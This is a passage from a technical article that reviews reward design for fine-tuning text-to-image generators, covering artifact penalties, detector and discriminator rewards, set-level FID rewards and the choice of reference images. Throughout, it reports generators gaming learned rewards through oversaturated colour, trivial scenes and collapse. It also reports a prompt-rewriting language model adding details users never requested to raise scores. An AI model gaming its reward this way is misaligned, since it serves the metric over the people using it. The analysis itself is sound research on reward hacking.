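- HPS led to vivid colours and striking backgrounds, and the evaluation scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.
- An object detector, which checks for the requested objects, led to simple scenes built around a single object.
- A vision-language model fine-tuned to judge the match between image and prompt also led to simple, object-centred scenes.

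A large object on a plain background is easy to detect, so the last two results follow from what those rewards measure. Such a picture can look natural but lack the setting and variety a user might want.

All three rewards also left malformed structures in the images, such as a human body with a bear's head, and so did a combination of HPS and the detector. To penalise these, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 generated images, some with such faults and some without. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B a yes-or-no question about artifacts in the image. The score is

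$$a(x) = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers.

The 200 images served only to improve the wording of the question, which started as "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" In each round, a language model studied images misjudged under the current wording and proposed new wordings. The best ones went through to the next round. Hong and colleagues give an example of a resulting question, which lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

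They then compared reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one malformed picture for the same prompt. ArtifactReward had an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.68 for ImageReward and 0.53 for HPS. The LAION aesthetic predictor had an accuracy of 0.42, so it rated the malformed picture higher more often than not. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Hong and colleagues do not say whether these pairs were separate from the images used to improve the question, so 0.80 may be too high.

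### More realism, little more consistency

The next table shows the results of adding ArtifactReward to the training. GPT-4o rated the images for consistency with the prompt and for realism. The two sizes of Janus-Pro have about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
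| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| HPS, ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Object detector, ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.630 |
| Prompt-matching judge | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| Prompt-matching judge, ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.467 | 0.636 |

On the smaller model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.452 to 0.576 but consistency only from 0.296 to 0.300. With the detector, consistency rose from 0.291 to 0.315. Hong and colleagues also tried two mixtures of rewards. Over all five settings and both model sizes, realism rose by 0.10 on average and consistency by 0.013.

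The small gain in consistency does not prove that HPS's errors persisted, because the test prompts require general knowledge. For example, a model must draw mooncakes when the prompt is for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and a reward for realism will not teach it to draw them if it cannot already.

The larger model is more informative because its consistency before training is a fair baseline. Training on HPS lowered consistency from 0.434 to 0.416, and ArtifactReward recovered about half of the loss while realism rose well above its original level. On a second benchmark with different automatic judges, the match to the prompt similarly fell from 0.542 to 0.521 under HPS and recovered to 0.528 with ArtifactReward. These differences are small and come without margins of error, but on both benchmarks the pictures became more realistic than the original model's and still followed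 the prompt less well.

The experiment supports part of the reply. ArtifactReward removed faults that the other rewards had missed, and Hong and colleagues report that it also made the colours more balanced. They did not try a run with less weight on HPS, so some of the improvement in colour may have come from diluting HPS with a second reward.

ArtifactReward cannot correct the rest because it does not depend on the prompt. If two pictures are equally free of artifacts, $a(x)$ is the same for both, and only HPS determines which gets the higher reward. ArtifactReward does not penalise a centred object on a plain background, or an attractive face when the prompt specified an unattractive one.

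### Training against detectors of AI images

A stricter realism reward could use networks trained to tell AI-generated images from photographs. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev to evade two such networks. One detects visible signs such as greasy skin, and the other detects statistical traces that people cannot see. Even this method needs a third reward, for matching the prompt, to keep the generator from gaining realism by ignoring the request.

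Vision-language models rated FLUX.1-dev's images as more realistic than real photographs of the same subjects 13% of the time before training and 43% after. The training included ordinary fine-tuning as well as the detector rewards, so the detectors may not account for the whole gain. The images were also harder for a detector not used in training to identify, so it is less likely that the generator had only learned tricks specific to the two detectors.

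Ye and colleagues also trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts so that the images would score higher. Images made from the rewritten prompts won 50% of comparisons with real photographs. The language model learned to add scenic detail, "flaws and imperfections" and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". These additions make a picture look more like a real photograph, but the user had not asked for them, and they would be a fault for someone who wanted a clean studio portrait.

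### Learning from reference images

A reward can compare the generator's output with reference images instead of relying on a definition of realism set in advance. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and the generator receives a higher reward for images that the discriminator misclassifies as references. *AdaNAT* (2024) used such a reward and updated the discriminator throughout training to make the reward harder to exploit.

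In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 3. In one version, they started with PickScore as the reward model. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than the reference images, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained part of PickScore to prefer the references. The final PickScore was 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary training with Flow-GRPO. But expert raters preferred the new method's images for quality in 70% of comparisons.

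In another version, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a discriminator built on DINOv2, a vision network trained without human labels. Raters preferred these images to the original model's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and GenEval accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.69. They acknowledge that using the retrained PickScore still tended to lower image quality compared with the original model, and that a related method for legible text slightly reduced aesthetics.

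Their reference images, eight for each prompt, came from another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than from photographs. When the references were anime or science-fiction pictures instead, the generator being trained moved toward that style. Mao and colleagues list "richer color saturation" among the improvements from the DINOv2 version, though other researchers count that kind of change as reward hacking when HPS produces it.

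### The new target

A short calculation shows what a discriminator adds to an ordinary reward. Let $q$ be the distribution of the reference images and $p_\theta$ that of the generator. As Beltran-Velez and colleagues explain, a perfect discriminator outputs $D = q/(q+p_\theta)$, so that

$$\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \log\frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)} .$$

Add this to a reward $r$ with weight $\lambda$ and keep the discriminator up to date as the generator changes. The average total reward is then

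$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{p_\theta}[r] - \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q), \qquad\text{with its maximum at}\qquad p^*(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)} .$$

This is the same tilted distribution as before, with the reference collection in place of the original generator. Images unlike any reference, such as adversarial noise and malformed bodies, become rare. But if the references include both muted and vivid pictures, a reward that overvalues vivid colour will still favour the vivid ones.

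Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sum in *FAIL*. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv3, on a discriminator, or on both, with 13,000 images from a Gemini model as references. On a benchmark of prompt-following, the generator scored 58.5 with HPSv3 alone, 62.2 with the discriminator alone and 60.9 with both. Adding the discriminator to HPSv3 therefore closed much of the gap in prompt-following, but the discriminator alone still did better. The combination also had the highest HPSv3 score (12.94, against 12.21 for HPSv3 alone), so the reference images did not simply lower the preference score.

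### How discriminators fail

A generator can also exploit a discriminator, because the discriminator is itself a learned network. Ma and colleagues trained a reward model on the reference images and then left it fixed. The prompt-following score reached 59.8 after 50 steps and fell to 58.0 by step 400, while similar training with a continually updated discriminator reached 62.2. Even with updates, one version of their method, which used only the discriminator's scores and not its gradients, collapsed after about 450 steps. The version with gradients was still improving at step 2,000, although it did worst with the smallest of the three discriminators they tried.

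Beltran-Velez and colleagues used a fixed discriminator that distinguished ImageNet photographs from the original generator's images. It improved one generator's FID without guidance from 9.38 to 2.62. With another generator, the images moved closer to the photographs as the discriminator's weight rose to between 5 and 10. At higher weights they moved further away, and by 40 the generator had collapsed.

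A discriminator that Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained from scratch distinguished photographs from generated images 95% of the time, but it was the worst reward of those compared. It may have relied on faint traces that make no difference to a viewer. The best discriminators used DINOv2's existing features, which mostly describe visible content.

The discriminator also has to learn at about the right pace. In *AdvDMD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a discriminator to train generators that need only a few denoising steps, and found its scores unstable and poorly calibrated early on. They therefore began with more of another kind of training and brought in the full reward later. Their four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 outperformed the original, run with 40 steps, on a benchmark of detailed prompts.

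### Testing a whole set

Testing images one at a time can reveal a malformed hand, but not that a generator draws nearly the same picture every time. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about PickScore and ImageReward. Ban and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with FLUX.2. They could detect garbled text in a single image, but they needed a second image from the original generator to judge photographic drift.

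FID compares whole sets of images, but its single score for thousands of images doesn't identify which ones to reward. To solve this, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, generated 5,000 images, replaced 50 with new ones of the same classes, and measured the FID of the altered set against ImageNet. The 50 new images shared a reward, which was higher when the FID was lower.

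The generator was SiT, which generates images of ImageNet classes. Training it on ImageReward until the score stopped rising worsened its FID from 8.30 to 34.26, and the images became much less varied and showed strange rainbow patterns. Training on the set-level reward improved FID to 5.77. A similar distance based on DINOv2, which was not part of the reward, fell from 230 to 165, so the gain was not specific to the network behind FID.

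*Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) instead scores each image by its effect on the FID of the generator's current output. The same image can receive a different reward later in training because its effect on FID depends on what else the generator is producing.

One of the rewards from Passaro and colleagues has a simple formula:

$$r_{\text{set}}(x) = \mathbb E_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[d(x,x')\big] - \mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[d(x,y)\big],$$

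where $d$ measures how different two images are. An image earns more if it differs from the generator's other images and resembles the references.

Suppose 95% of the pictures generated for the prompt "photo of a doctor" show a White doctor. For simplicity, let $d$ be 0 if two pictures are in the same category (White or non-White) and 1 otherwise.

| White doctors in the reference set | Reward for a White doctor | Reward for a non-White doctor |
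|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| 62% | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The set-level reward can therefore detect the shift, which isn't visible in any single picture. But the pictures are the same in every row, so whether there is anything to correct depends entirely on the reference set.

A real distance would also have to be sensitive to the feature in question. Passaro and colleagues compute theirs on compressed images, where a different background probably changes the distance more than a different face does. Beltran-Velez and colleagues note more generally that their method leaves unchanged whatever the chosen features do not represent.

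### Choosing the reference

The reference must also suit the prompt. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of doctors and nurses, but makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman. A test that pooled the two prompts and measured only the share of women would get 50% and pass the generator. Comparing each prompt separately avoids this, but then every prompt needs its own references. A prompt for a portrait in dim light should be compared with portraits in dim light, and someone has to decide which pictures qualify.

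Passaro and colleagues use the original generator as the reference for each prompt, so they don't need to collect images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a GenEval score of 0.96. Diversity fell from 0.302 before training to 0.174 with a KL-style penalty alone, and to between 0.193 and 0.225 with a set-level reward added. They acknowledge that using the original generator as the reference preserves its biases along with its variety. For example, if the original generator nearly always drew White doctors, the set-level reward would help preserve that bias.

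Outside references have their own biases. Ma and colleagues warn that their method will copy any bias in its reference images. ImageNet is also a selection, although Li and colleagues write that matching the data more faithfully avoids "introducing external biases". A generator that matched ImageNet's tench photographs would keep drawing the anglers' hands and faces.

For the doctors, the reference could be photographs found online, a sample that matches the medical workforce of some country, or a set with equal numbers from each group. Every picture in all three could be a genuine photograph, so no measure of realism can determine which reference to use. Statistics can show who works as a doctor in a given country, but not which country to use when the user names none, or whether pictures of doctors should match the current workforce at all.

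The same is true of colour. Competition photographs and phone snapshots are equally real, but a generator trained to match competition photographs would probably produce stronger colours. Choosing which to match requires a judgement about how pictures should look, which the preference model was supposed to provide.
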